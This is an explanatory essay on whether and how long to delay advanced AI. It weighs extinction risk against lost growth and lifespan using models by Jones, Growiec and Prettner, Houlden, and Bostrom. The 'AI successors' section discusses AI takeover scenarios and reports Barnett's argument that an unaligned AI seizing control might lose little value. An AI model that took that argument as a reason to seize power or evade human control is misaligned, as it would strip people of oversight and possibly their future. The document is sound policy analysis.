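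A footnote sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. This is the most important omission for a decision about AI, and Rendall addresses it in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Superintelligence may be what Gan calls a step hazard, a danger that humanity faces only once, during the transition to it. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might also suppress the other dangers. Rendall thinks it is reasonable to assign a 5 or 10 percent probability to something securing humanity's long-term survival, and admits that this is a subjective judgement.

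Even a 5 percent chance of a billion-year future would undo most of Thorstad's reduction, because that chance is worth 50 million years. A one-year delay would then break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in 50 million. L falls to a few centuries only if a person is almost certain that serious dangers will persist.

Uncertainty about the risk of extinction also makes the expected loss larger. Rendall cites the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving another 10,000 years. At a tenth of that rate, its chance is 37 percent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18 percent, because nearly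 all of it comes from the lower rate.

Assuming that humanity would survive for a full billion years is still hard to justify. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of an extinction risk of only 0.001 percent per thousand years, which leaves humanity a 0.0045 percent chance of lasting that long. But humanity would survive 100 million years on average, so L would still be enormous.

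### AI successors

An AI that took over might build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that this removes much of the usual reason for treating an AI takeover as an astronomical loss. He uses "unaligned" to mean AIs that don't share human preferences. A utilitarian who cares about all conscious beings has no reason to prefer human ones, so the loss depends on whether an AI civilisation would contain less well-being than a human one.

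Barnett sees no strong reason to expect that it would. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may be common in complex minds. AIs that learn from human writing will probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Few humans are utilitarians, so if humans keep control, Barnett expects them to use most of their resources for their own comfort and to create any conscious AIs mainly to produce goods efficiently.

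Suppose the AI civilisation is worth q times as much as the human future it replaces. A takeover then loses only 1 − q of that future's value. If q is 0.5, the loss is half as large, which hardly matters when the starting figure is astronomical. If future people outweigh the present population by 1,000 to one, q has to reach 0.999 before the loss of future value is no larger than the loss of everyone now alive. If q is above 1, the takeover makes the future more valuable. Barnett's argument therefore reduces L substantially only if the expected value of q is close to 1 or higher. He thinks this is plausible because he sees considerations on both sides and neither side is clearly stronger.

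Critics doubt that the two sides balance. Someone who sets out to create as many good lives as possible will probably create far more than economic activity would as a by-product. Some humans already have that aim, and others may come to share it after long reflection. An AI with values from a flawed training process might fill the universe with something that has little value by human standards, even if the AI is conscious. Barnett answers that an AI's enjoyment counts just as much even if its motives are selfish.

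A takeover is also evidence about the values of the AI responsible. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* predicts that AIs will, on average, have better values than a typical person. But an AI that seizes control probably has much worse values than the average AI. The relevant q is therefore the value of a civilisation built by the kind of AI that takes power, which is likely to be lower than the figure for AIs in general.

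Others reject the impartial standard and value humanity's survival for its own sake, much as people care about their families. Barnett considers this a bias towards humans, but concedes in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that his view is controversial and likely to stay unpopular among effective altruists, whose movement has made existential risk one of its main causes. The argument also applies only if working AIs outlast humanity. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves, there would be no successors and q would be zero.

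### The worked example with future people

Suppose future people count for 1,000 times as much as the present population. Thorstad's formula gives roughly this multiple for a risk of 0.1 percent a century, if each future century counts as one population of today's size. L then rises from 8.2 billion lives to about 8.2 trillion. The table shows the break-even risk reduction for a one-year delay, with two intermediate cases based on the objections.

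| Who counts | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | one in 1,300 | one in 130 |
| Future people at 4 times the present population (20% risk a century) | one in 6,600 | one in 660 |
| Future people at 1,000 times, but AI successors preserve 99% of the value | one in 14,500 | one in 1,450 |
| Future people at 1,000 times, no successors of value | one in 1.3 million | one in 130,000 |

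The bottom row leaves out any harm that delay does to future people. If they lose a full year out of a future of 100,000 years, the loss from delay grows by 82 million lives' worth of value. This raises the break-even figures to about one in 93,000 and one in 57,000. The true increase is probably smaller, because people would still live through the extra year without advanced AI and would lose only the improvement it would have brought.

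With thresholds this low, the decision depends much less on the forgone gain than on whether delay lowers the risk at all. If a one-year pause instead raised the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about 820 million lives, 13 times the number of people who die in a year.

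## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

So far, both sides of the break-even condition have used a fixed value of life, but growth raises that value because richer people will pay more to stay alive. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) allows for this when modeling whether society should use advanced AI at all. In its models, the highest extinction risk worth accepting ranges from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent, depending mainly on whether well-being has a ceiling and whether AI lengthens lives.

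### When to switch AI off

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper, begins with an AI that society can run for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces an extinction hazard δ. Both the growth and the danger stop when society switches it off. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume e^(gT) times as much as before, forever.

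Let v(c) be the value of a year of life to someone who consumes c a year, measured in years of that consumption. A $10 million life with 40 years left comes to about $250,000 a year, and Americans consume about $40,000 each, so v is about 6 today. Running the AI for another year brings growth of g and costs a chance δ of losing something worth v(c). It is worth continuing until the two are equal, which happens when

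v(c) = g / δ

The size of the population and the discount rate affect both sides equally, so they cancel.

Jones sets g at 10 percent, about five times the usual American growth rate. If δ is 1 percent, the first year raises consumption by 10 percent, and the risk is as bad as losing 6 percent, so society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If δ is 2 percent, the first year's risk is already as bad as losing 12 percent, so society should never start. Starting is worthwhile only if δ is below 1.67 percent a year. Jones made up both values of δ as illustrations, yet the small difference between them determines whether society should use the AI at all.

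With δ at 1 percent, how long it is best to run the AI depends on how quickly v rises with wealth. Under log utility, v rises from 6 to 10 only once consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction in that time. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent, so it is best to run the AI for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, the best length is 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

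People with different incomes should therefore accept different levels of risk from AI. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would start the AI at any hazard below 4 percent a year, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse anything above 0.8 percent. Jones infers that people in poor countries may be more willing to take the risk, and in SIEPR's article he adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. But the formula is a poor guide to the risks that people with very low incomes would accept. With γ at 2, it gives life no value for someone who consumes a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, yet many people live on less than that and want to go on living.

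### A ceiling on well-being

The difference between the 40-year run and the 4.5-year run comes from the utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, death has a utility of zero, and Jones chooses the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth 6. When γ is 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6, twice as much gives 6.5, ten times as much gives 6.9, and infinite consumption gives 7. Under log utility, ten times today's consumption gives 8.3, and utility has no upper limit.

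Someone who has 6 and can never have more than 7 should not accept a risk above one in seven, or 14 percent, even for infinite wealth. Jones's second model lowers this further by recognising that people who refuse AI still get richer, at 2 percent a year. Society now makes a single choice. It either refuses AI or accepts a one-time extinction risk and has faster growth from then on. The cutoff δ* is the risk at which the two options are equally good:

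1 − δ* = (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

Jones discounts welfare at an effective 2 percent, with 1 percent for mortality and 1 percent for impatience after allowing for births. With γ at 2, refusing AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption to each person. Growth of 10 percent is worth about 342 years, and an immediate singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite, is worth 350. The highest extinction risk worth accepting is therefore 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 7.1 percent for infinite consumption.

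The table gives the cutoffs for several values of γ. Jones reports all the rows except the one for γ = 1.5, which follows from the same formula.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
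| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100 percent, so even the smallest chance of survival makes the gamble worthwhile. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a form of fanaticism.

The economist Philip Trammell objects that new products may raise the ceiling, as Houlden (2024) reports in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could buy an antibiotic, so an infinitely rich person can live better today than one could then. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 and nothing else could, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1 percent to about 19 percent.

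The value of a year of life matters as much as the ceiling. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and an AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. They find that a planner acting for humanity should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent (one passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent). Log utility raises the limit to 45 percent, and a γ of 2 lowers it to about 0.001 percent. The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. This is consistent with the 0.28 percent limit, because discounting at 3 percent leaves everything after year 196 with only 0.28 percent of the future's weight.

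These limits are far below Jones's because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, and 47,000 years when γ is 2. Using Jones's value of 6 in their baseline raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Jones's value is easier to defend because it at least matches what Americans will pay to avoid small risks. Growiec and Prettner advise caution about their results because nobody knows whether the γ that describes how people spread spending over time also describes their willingness to risk extinction.

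### Longer lives

Jones also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Extra consumption soon brings well-being close to its ceiling, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. Because the gain and the risk are both measured in years of life, the ceiling has little effect on the trade-off between them. In the model, lower mortality reduces the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of well-being worth a third more. A one-in-four chance of losing the larger stream cancels that gain, which is why the cutoffs for γ of 2 and 3 are all a little above 25 percent. Faster growth adds little to these cutoffs. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the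 cutoff at γ = 2 would still be about 26 percent.

Jones assumes both that the halving happens and that it is immediate. If it came 20 years after society adopted AI, the cutoff would fall from 29 percent to about 23 percent, and if it came after 50 years, to about 15 percent. Even so, a moderate gain in lifespan justifies more risk than unlimited wealth does. In Bostrom's timing model, which counts only people alive today, high risks are also often worth accepting for the sake of longer lives.

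Putting more weight on the future can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI only makes people richer, a lower discount rate increases the value of what extinction would destroy, and the cutoff falls towards zero. This agrees with Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste". But if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises above 90 percent. Jones reaches that figure by lowering the effective discount rate to 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The future with AI is then worth about eleven times as much as the future without it, so accepting a ten-in-eleven risk of extinction would nearly break even.

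Much of that elevenfold gain consists of additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so halving deaths makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and after a thousand years there are almost 150 times as many people as there would have been. He therefore gives another example in which the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long, so the population doubles and then stays level. Without discounting, a utilitarian would still accept a risk of up to 50 percent in this case, but the 90 percent figure depends on endless population growth.

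Both examples treat having twice as many people as twice as good. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony varies that assumption. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and each added person counts fully, the acceptable risk is 52 percent. If additional people count for less as the population grows, the acceptable risk can be as low as 8 percent.

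### Refusing forever or waiting a year

Jones's cutoffs come from comparing using AI now with never using it. Most proposals for delay fall between the two, and Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

Even when using an AI is better than refusing it forever, waiting a year can be better still. Suppose an AI would bring 10 percent growth, halve mortality and carry a 20 percent risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the cutoff is 29 percent, so using it is better than permanent refusal. But by Jones's formulas, adopting it a year later is better than adopting it now if the delay lowers the risk by more than about 0.26 percentage points. If the AI only raised growth and its risk was 4 percent, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.12 points to be worthwhile.

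Society may also face the choice more than once. Harsimony warns that a society that keeps gambling up to the cutoff will eventually destroy itself. This is true if every gamble can multiply welfare again, as it could if the population grew without limit. If total welfare has a limit, the accepted risks shrink as society approaches it. In Jones's baseline with γ at 2, the best possible outcome is infinite consumption with no deaths, which is worth 700 years of today's consumption. If society stayed within the cutoff each time, the combined risk on the way there would never exceed about 54 percent, however many gambles it took, though that is still a very large risk to reach through choices that each looked reasonable.

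Houlden extends Jones's first model in two ways that matter for delay. The first lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year whenever AI is off. Under almost-log utility, this cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15. In some other cases the planner never switches AI on, including at γ = 2, where Jones's model had it running for 4.5 years. With a 2 percent discount rate, a year of growth at 10 percent instead of 2 is worth about 2 years of today's consumption to each person, which is less than the loss of 3.25 years' worth from a 1 percent risk of extinction.

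Houlden then adds a pause during which researchers make AI safer. In one version, AI brings 30 percent growth at a hazard of 1 percent a year, and a six-month pause lowers that hazard by a twentieth or a tenth. Houlden reports that the pause raises welfare, by up to 3.27 percent, when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls by a tenth. In every other case he finds a loss. This is hard to reproduce. Solving the model as Houlden describes it, with γ at 2, a 2 percent discount rate and a hazard that falls by a tenth, gives a gain of about 0.2 percent.

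In the other version, the planner chooses how long to pause, and the hazard falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. Houlden originally found that pauses of 5 or 13 years could be best, but that a planner with a higher γ should not pause at all. In August 2025 he added a correction, because the code had returned pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. With the new code, pausing is best in some cases where the original result was not to pause.

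A pause can make a large difference. With γ at 2, a 2 percent discount rate and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause is about 14 years. The hazard drops from 1 percent a year to about 0.25 percent, and the planner then runs the AI for six years at a total risk of 1.5 percent. Without a pause, the best run would be 2.4 years at a total risk of 2.4 percent. The planner gets more growth at lower risk by pausing, but only because the model assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden stresses that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety.

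### When everyone dies together

Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that treating them differently could lower the cutoffs.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows when extinction risk matters more than the ordinary risk of death. Let m be each person's annual chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the annual chance of human extinction. A purely selfish person discounts the future at about m + M, so the two risks count equally. But someone who values the well-being of their whole family line discounts it at about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, only M is left, because a family can outlast the deaths of its members by having children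 but cannot outlast extinction. An ordinary death rate of 1 percent a year then does not shorten the family's expected future, while an extinction risk of 1 percent a year limits it to about 100 years on average.

This weakens Jones's largest cutoffs, because they depend on counting a lower death rate as compensation for extinction risk. The effect is greatest if welfare means the average well-being of the people alive at each date. Halving ordinary mortality then adds nothing, and the cutoff for 10 percent growth at γ = 2 returns to about 5 percent or less. But this view also has the odd implication that a person's death is no loss if someone equally well off takes their place, which is not how most people think about their own lives or their parents'.

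Growiec and Prettner also conclude that, because extinction risk makes the future less certain, people who come to believe in it should become more impatient and therefore less willing to pay now for safety later. This holds for danger that people can't remove, for the same reason that Thorstad's constant risk shrinks the value of survival. It is less convincing for danger that they can remove, because a larger risk also leaves more for safety spending to prevent. That is why the best level of spending rose with the initial risk in Jones's spending model.

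## Does the answer change if only people alive today count?

Counting only people alive today greatly weakens the case for very long delays, because most of those people would die before the delay ended. It often still leaves a case for waiting some years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how long to wait before launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) if it could halt ageing but might also kill everyone. In most cases in his basic model, the best wait is less than ten years, and in many it is zero. But people in that model die about three times as fast as they do now, and correcting this adds years to some waits.

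### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which he gets by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

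(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33 percent. Jones's cutoffs also rose sharply when AI lengthened lives, but he assumed only a halving of the death rate.

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A patient may reasonably accept a large chance of dying during the operation if the alternative is certain death within months.

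The gain lost to delay is large in this model, because someone who dies a year before ageing ends loses the whole extended life. If people have a one in 40 chance of dying each year and the launch is safe, the average person loses almost 35 years of expected life from a one-year delay. That is nearly as much as the 40 years they would have without superintelligence. If the delay lasted a century, 92 percent of the people alive at its start would die before it ended, so for them it would be almost as bad as extinction.

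The length of the extended life hardly affects the break-even condition for a short delay. People who die waiting and people who die in a catastrophe each lose 1,400 years, so the 1,400 cancels. When the remaining risk is low, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about the share of people who die in a year. If one person in 40 dies each year, that is about 2.5 percentage points. The earlier worked example gave 0.76 points because it used the actual number of deaths.

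### When to launch

The 97 percent limit applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research is lowering the risk, it may be better to launch later, even when launching now is better than never launching. Bostrom uses a second model to calculate the best time to launch.

Let P be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m0 be the annual death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, so that an extended life lasts 1/m1 years on average. Waiting a little longer has one cost and two benefits, which can all be expressed in years of life per year of waiting:

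- People die at the rate m0, and each loses an extended life that they had a 1 − P chance of getting. The cost is m0 × (1 − P) / m1.
- Everyone else lives through the wait, which is worth 1.
- The risk falls by r × P, and each unit of risk removed saves an extended life. This is worth r × P / m1.

It is best to launch when the cost has risen to equal the benefits:

m0 × (1 − P) / m1 = 1 + r × P / m1

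Multiplying both sides by m1 and solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If the current risk is higher than this threshold, people alive today should wait. With Bostrom's figures, m0 is 1/40, or 0.025, and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 (slightly more than 0.10, because the risk falls continuously). The threshold is then 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is about 9.4 years, the time the risk takes to fall to the threshold. If it starts at 20 percent, the best wait is eight months, and if it starts at 5 percent, launching immediately is best.

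The more slowly safety research reduces the risk, the more risk it is worth accepting. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold for launching is 3.4 percent, and a 50 percent risk falls to that level in 3.9 years. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the threshold is 69 percent, so it is best to launch immediately at 50 percent. Waiting would still make the launch safer, but too slowly to make up for the deaths in the meantime. In Bostrom's results, the longest waits occur when the risk starts very high and falls slowly, such as 58 years for a 99 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year.

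A commenter on Bostrom's post on the forum LessWrong objected that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and thought that a million years would make it best to launch immediately in all but extreme cases. This is true of the choice between now and never, where the limit would rise to almost 100 percent. In the timing model, however, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent when risk falls by 10 percent a year, because the length of the extended life nearly cancels out. But if people would live only 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be 6.4 percent, and it would be best to wait more than 19 years if the risk started at 50 percent.

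### How fast people are dying

The death rate before the launch, m0, matters much more than the length of the extended life. Bostrom sets it at a constant 1/40 a year because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. For 8.2 billion people, this rate implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, compared with the 62 million that actually occur.

The actual death rate is about 0.76 percent. Using it in the formula, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, lowers today's threshold from 19 percent to about 6 percent. A launch with a 15 percent risk is therefore worth postponing, whereas under Bostrom's death rate it would be worth making immediately.

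A constant rate of 0.76 percent would also be wrong, because it implies that the average person has 132 years left. Few people die each year now because so many are young, but the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The UN projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will be at age 80 or above, compared with 17 percent in 1995. Bostrom's constant rate gives roughly the right average remaining lifespan, but it overstates how many people die early in the wait, when the decision to launch or wait has to be made.

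A simple way to match both facts is to start the death rate at 0.76 percent and let it rise by about 3.7 percent a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. The threshold then rises as people age, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to that threshold. The table compares the three assumptions, again with risk falling by 10 percent a year.

| Death rate of people alive today | Risk at launch | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
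|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year, constant | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 0.76% a year, constant | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.76% a year, rising by 3.7% a year | 8% to 10% | 8.4 years | 15 years |

The last row is approximate. Half of the people alive today are younger than about 31, so their death rate will probably rise more slowly at first, which would lengthen the waits further. The correction lengthens an eight-month wait to about eight years, but it does not support delaying for many decades. If the risk is already below 6 percent, launching immediately is still best.

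Another commenter asked whether a society that counts only the living would postpone the launch forever by repeating the calculation every year. In Bostrom's basic model it would not, because the risk falls during the wait. If the best wait is three years now, it will be two years a year from now. With realistic death rates, though, the objection is partly right. After 15 years, the population includes many children who were not alive at the start. They lower the average death rate, and therefore the threshold, so a government that counts everyone then alive has a reason to wait longer than the original population would have wanted. The wait still ends, because the risk keeps falling.

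### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications to the basic model. The table shows the best wait after each addition, assuming his constant death rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
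| With life also twice as good after launch | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With extra years of life also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the extended life lies far in the future. At 3 percent, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 years of life today, while an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as valuable. If the only options are AI now or never, discounting alone lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent.

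Discounting future benefits changes the best launch date most when safety research is slow. Without discounting, a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year justifies an immediate launch. With 3 percent discounting, the best wait is 29 years, or 76 years if the risk starts at 80 percent. Most people alive today would be dead after 76 years, but people who discount the future at that rate give little weight to the centuries they would miss.

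If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, it is worth launching sooner. But even if that life were infinitely good, the risk would still matter. With 3 percent discounting and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, launching immediately is never the best choice when the risk is above about 34 percent, because waiting improves people's chance of living that better life. If the improvement is large enough, impatience favors launching sooner instead of later, because waiting postpones the better life.

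The last addition reflects that ten more years probably mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore applies the standard utility function to discounted, quality-adjusted years of life, with a γ of 0.26 taken from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is a bad bet. This γ is far below the value of 2 in Jones's main examples because it describes how people value extra years of life instead of extra consumption.

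The risk at launch remains high in many cases even with all three additions. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 20.6 percent. If it starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best policy is to wait 46 years and then launch with a 60 percent chance of killing everyone.

### The old, the sick and the poor

People of different ages have conflicting interests, which an average death rate obscures. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has roughly the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so for that person m0 − m1 is close to zero and almost any launch risk is worth reducing further for now. For someone with a death rate of 0.1 a year, such as a seriously ill person, the threshold is about 48 percent if the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

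People whose lives are bad now also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore generally launch sooner than it would based on average figures. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries, though younger, have fewer years left on average because their life expectancy is lower, so their youth is not a reason to wait.

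The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If a full life is about 70 years and living longer adds little, old people have already had most of what matters, while a failed launch could take it from the young. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best wait significantly longer, but he rejects it. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that old people value being alive, but it doesn't settle how to weigh another thousand years of life against a child's chance of growing up.

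People also care about their families. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might still want to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, because young people may want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

### Pausing once the system exists

The basic model assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom's "multiphase" model drops both assumptions. Researchers first make moderate progress because they don't yet have the final system. Once they have AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence), they can test the actual system and use it in their research. He expects this to produce a burst of progress that slows as they solve the easier problems.

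In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until it arrives. Over the next 0.3 years, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent. It then falls by 25 percent over the following year, 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If the risk is 20 percent today, the best pause after AGI arrives is just under four months. If it is 50 percent today, the best pause is 1.3 years, by which time the risk is about 15 percent.

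Bostrom also lets the planner shorten the time before AGI. In the same scenario with a 20 percent risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. This brings the launch forward by four years and raises the risk at launch from about 8 percent to about 10.5 percent. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying makes sense partly because safety research in the model is so much faster once AGI exists. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect this, but his rates are only illustrative. If researchers needed years of earlier work to make good use of the finished system, skipping those years would be much more dangerous than the model implies.

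Safety tests can improve on a fixed pause. Bostrom supposes that the initial risk when AGI arrives is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work removes another 20 percent of the risk, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, but repeated failures still reveal the most dangerous systems.

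In the scenario where AGI is five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, where AGI is available immediately, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the average risk. Tests raise expected utility in all eight scenarios, by at most 3.6 percent. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed launch date. Bostrom warns that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

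Other medical advances would reduce the harm of waiting. If new treatments cut the death rate to 1/1,400 a year when AGI arrived, the best pause in the five-year scenario would rise from 1.3 to 6.1 years for a risk that starts at 50 percent. Even the expectation of such treatments would justify waiting longer, because people would be more likely to survive until a later launch. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely these advances are, although they could change his answer considerably. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that expensive treatments would be hard to distribute worldwide. He agreed that faster progress would favour a later launch, and added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which is another reason to pause late instead of early.

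All these models take the fall in risk as given. Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could increase the risk, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Is a 97 percent risk acceptable?

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One commenter used this to point out that, in the simplest model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the other 3 percent lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should prefer it, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

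Bostrom answered that it would be "highly misleading" to say the model shows that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only that, under the stated assumptions, life expectancy rises at any risk below that level. The model leaves out the falling value of extra years and how benefits are shared, which is why he built the later models. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The lottery would also leave some people with immensely long lives and others with almost no time to live, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

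The first part of this answer is right about the simplest model. As the commenter pointed out, it applies less well to the later models, because launching at high risk is also the best choice in some cases there. For example, the 60 percent risk after a 46-year wait comes from a model with discounting and diminishing returns.

Unequal access to the benefits would also change the figures. Another commenter suggested that only billionaires might receive the longest lives. If one person in a hundred received the treatments and everyone else lived as they do now, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be about 54 years instead of 1,400. The threshold in the basic timing model would fall from 19 percent to about 5 percent. Some commenters also feared that a failed launch, or a successful one controlled by a few powerful people, could leave many people in permanent servitude. Bostrom's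 models leave out outcomes worse than death.

### What people alive today want

A view that counts only people alive today can consider more than how long and how well they live. It can also count their wishes about what happens after they die. Jan Kulveit, one of the commenters, pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. If a woman wants humanity to continue after her death, extinction frustrates that wish, even on a view that gives no weight to people who don't exist yet.

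The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. He thinks that dismissing this preference because most people are confused about what is good for them would be unacceptably paternalistic when everyone's life is at stake. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before superintelligence is built, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. The surgery analogy is also weak here, because a patient normally decides whether to have an operation, and a failed operation doesn't kill the patient's children.

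Oliver Habryka, another commenter, compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and that humanity might not have survived if they had. As a different commenter noted, the comparison is unfair to people who hold the view out of concern for everyone now alive. But the point about earlier generations is serious, because every generation faces death and could use that to justify gambling with its descendants' existence.

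Bostrom replied to these criticisms that he does not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other moral views, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each view implies. His earlier papers worked out the implications of the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

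Habryka answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and pointed to long-term rules on nuclear waste and climate change. Another commenter doubted that most people care strongly about humanity's distant future. He or she cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Birth rates are weak evidence, because someone can want few children and still want humanity to survive.

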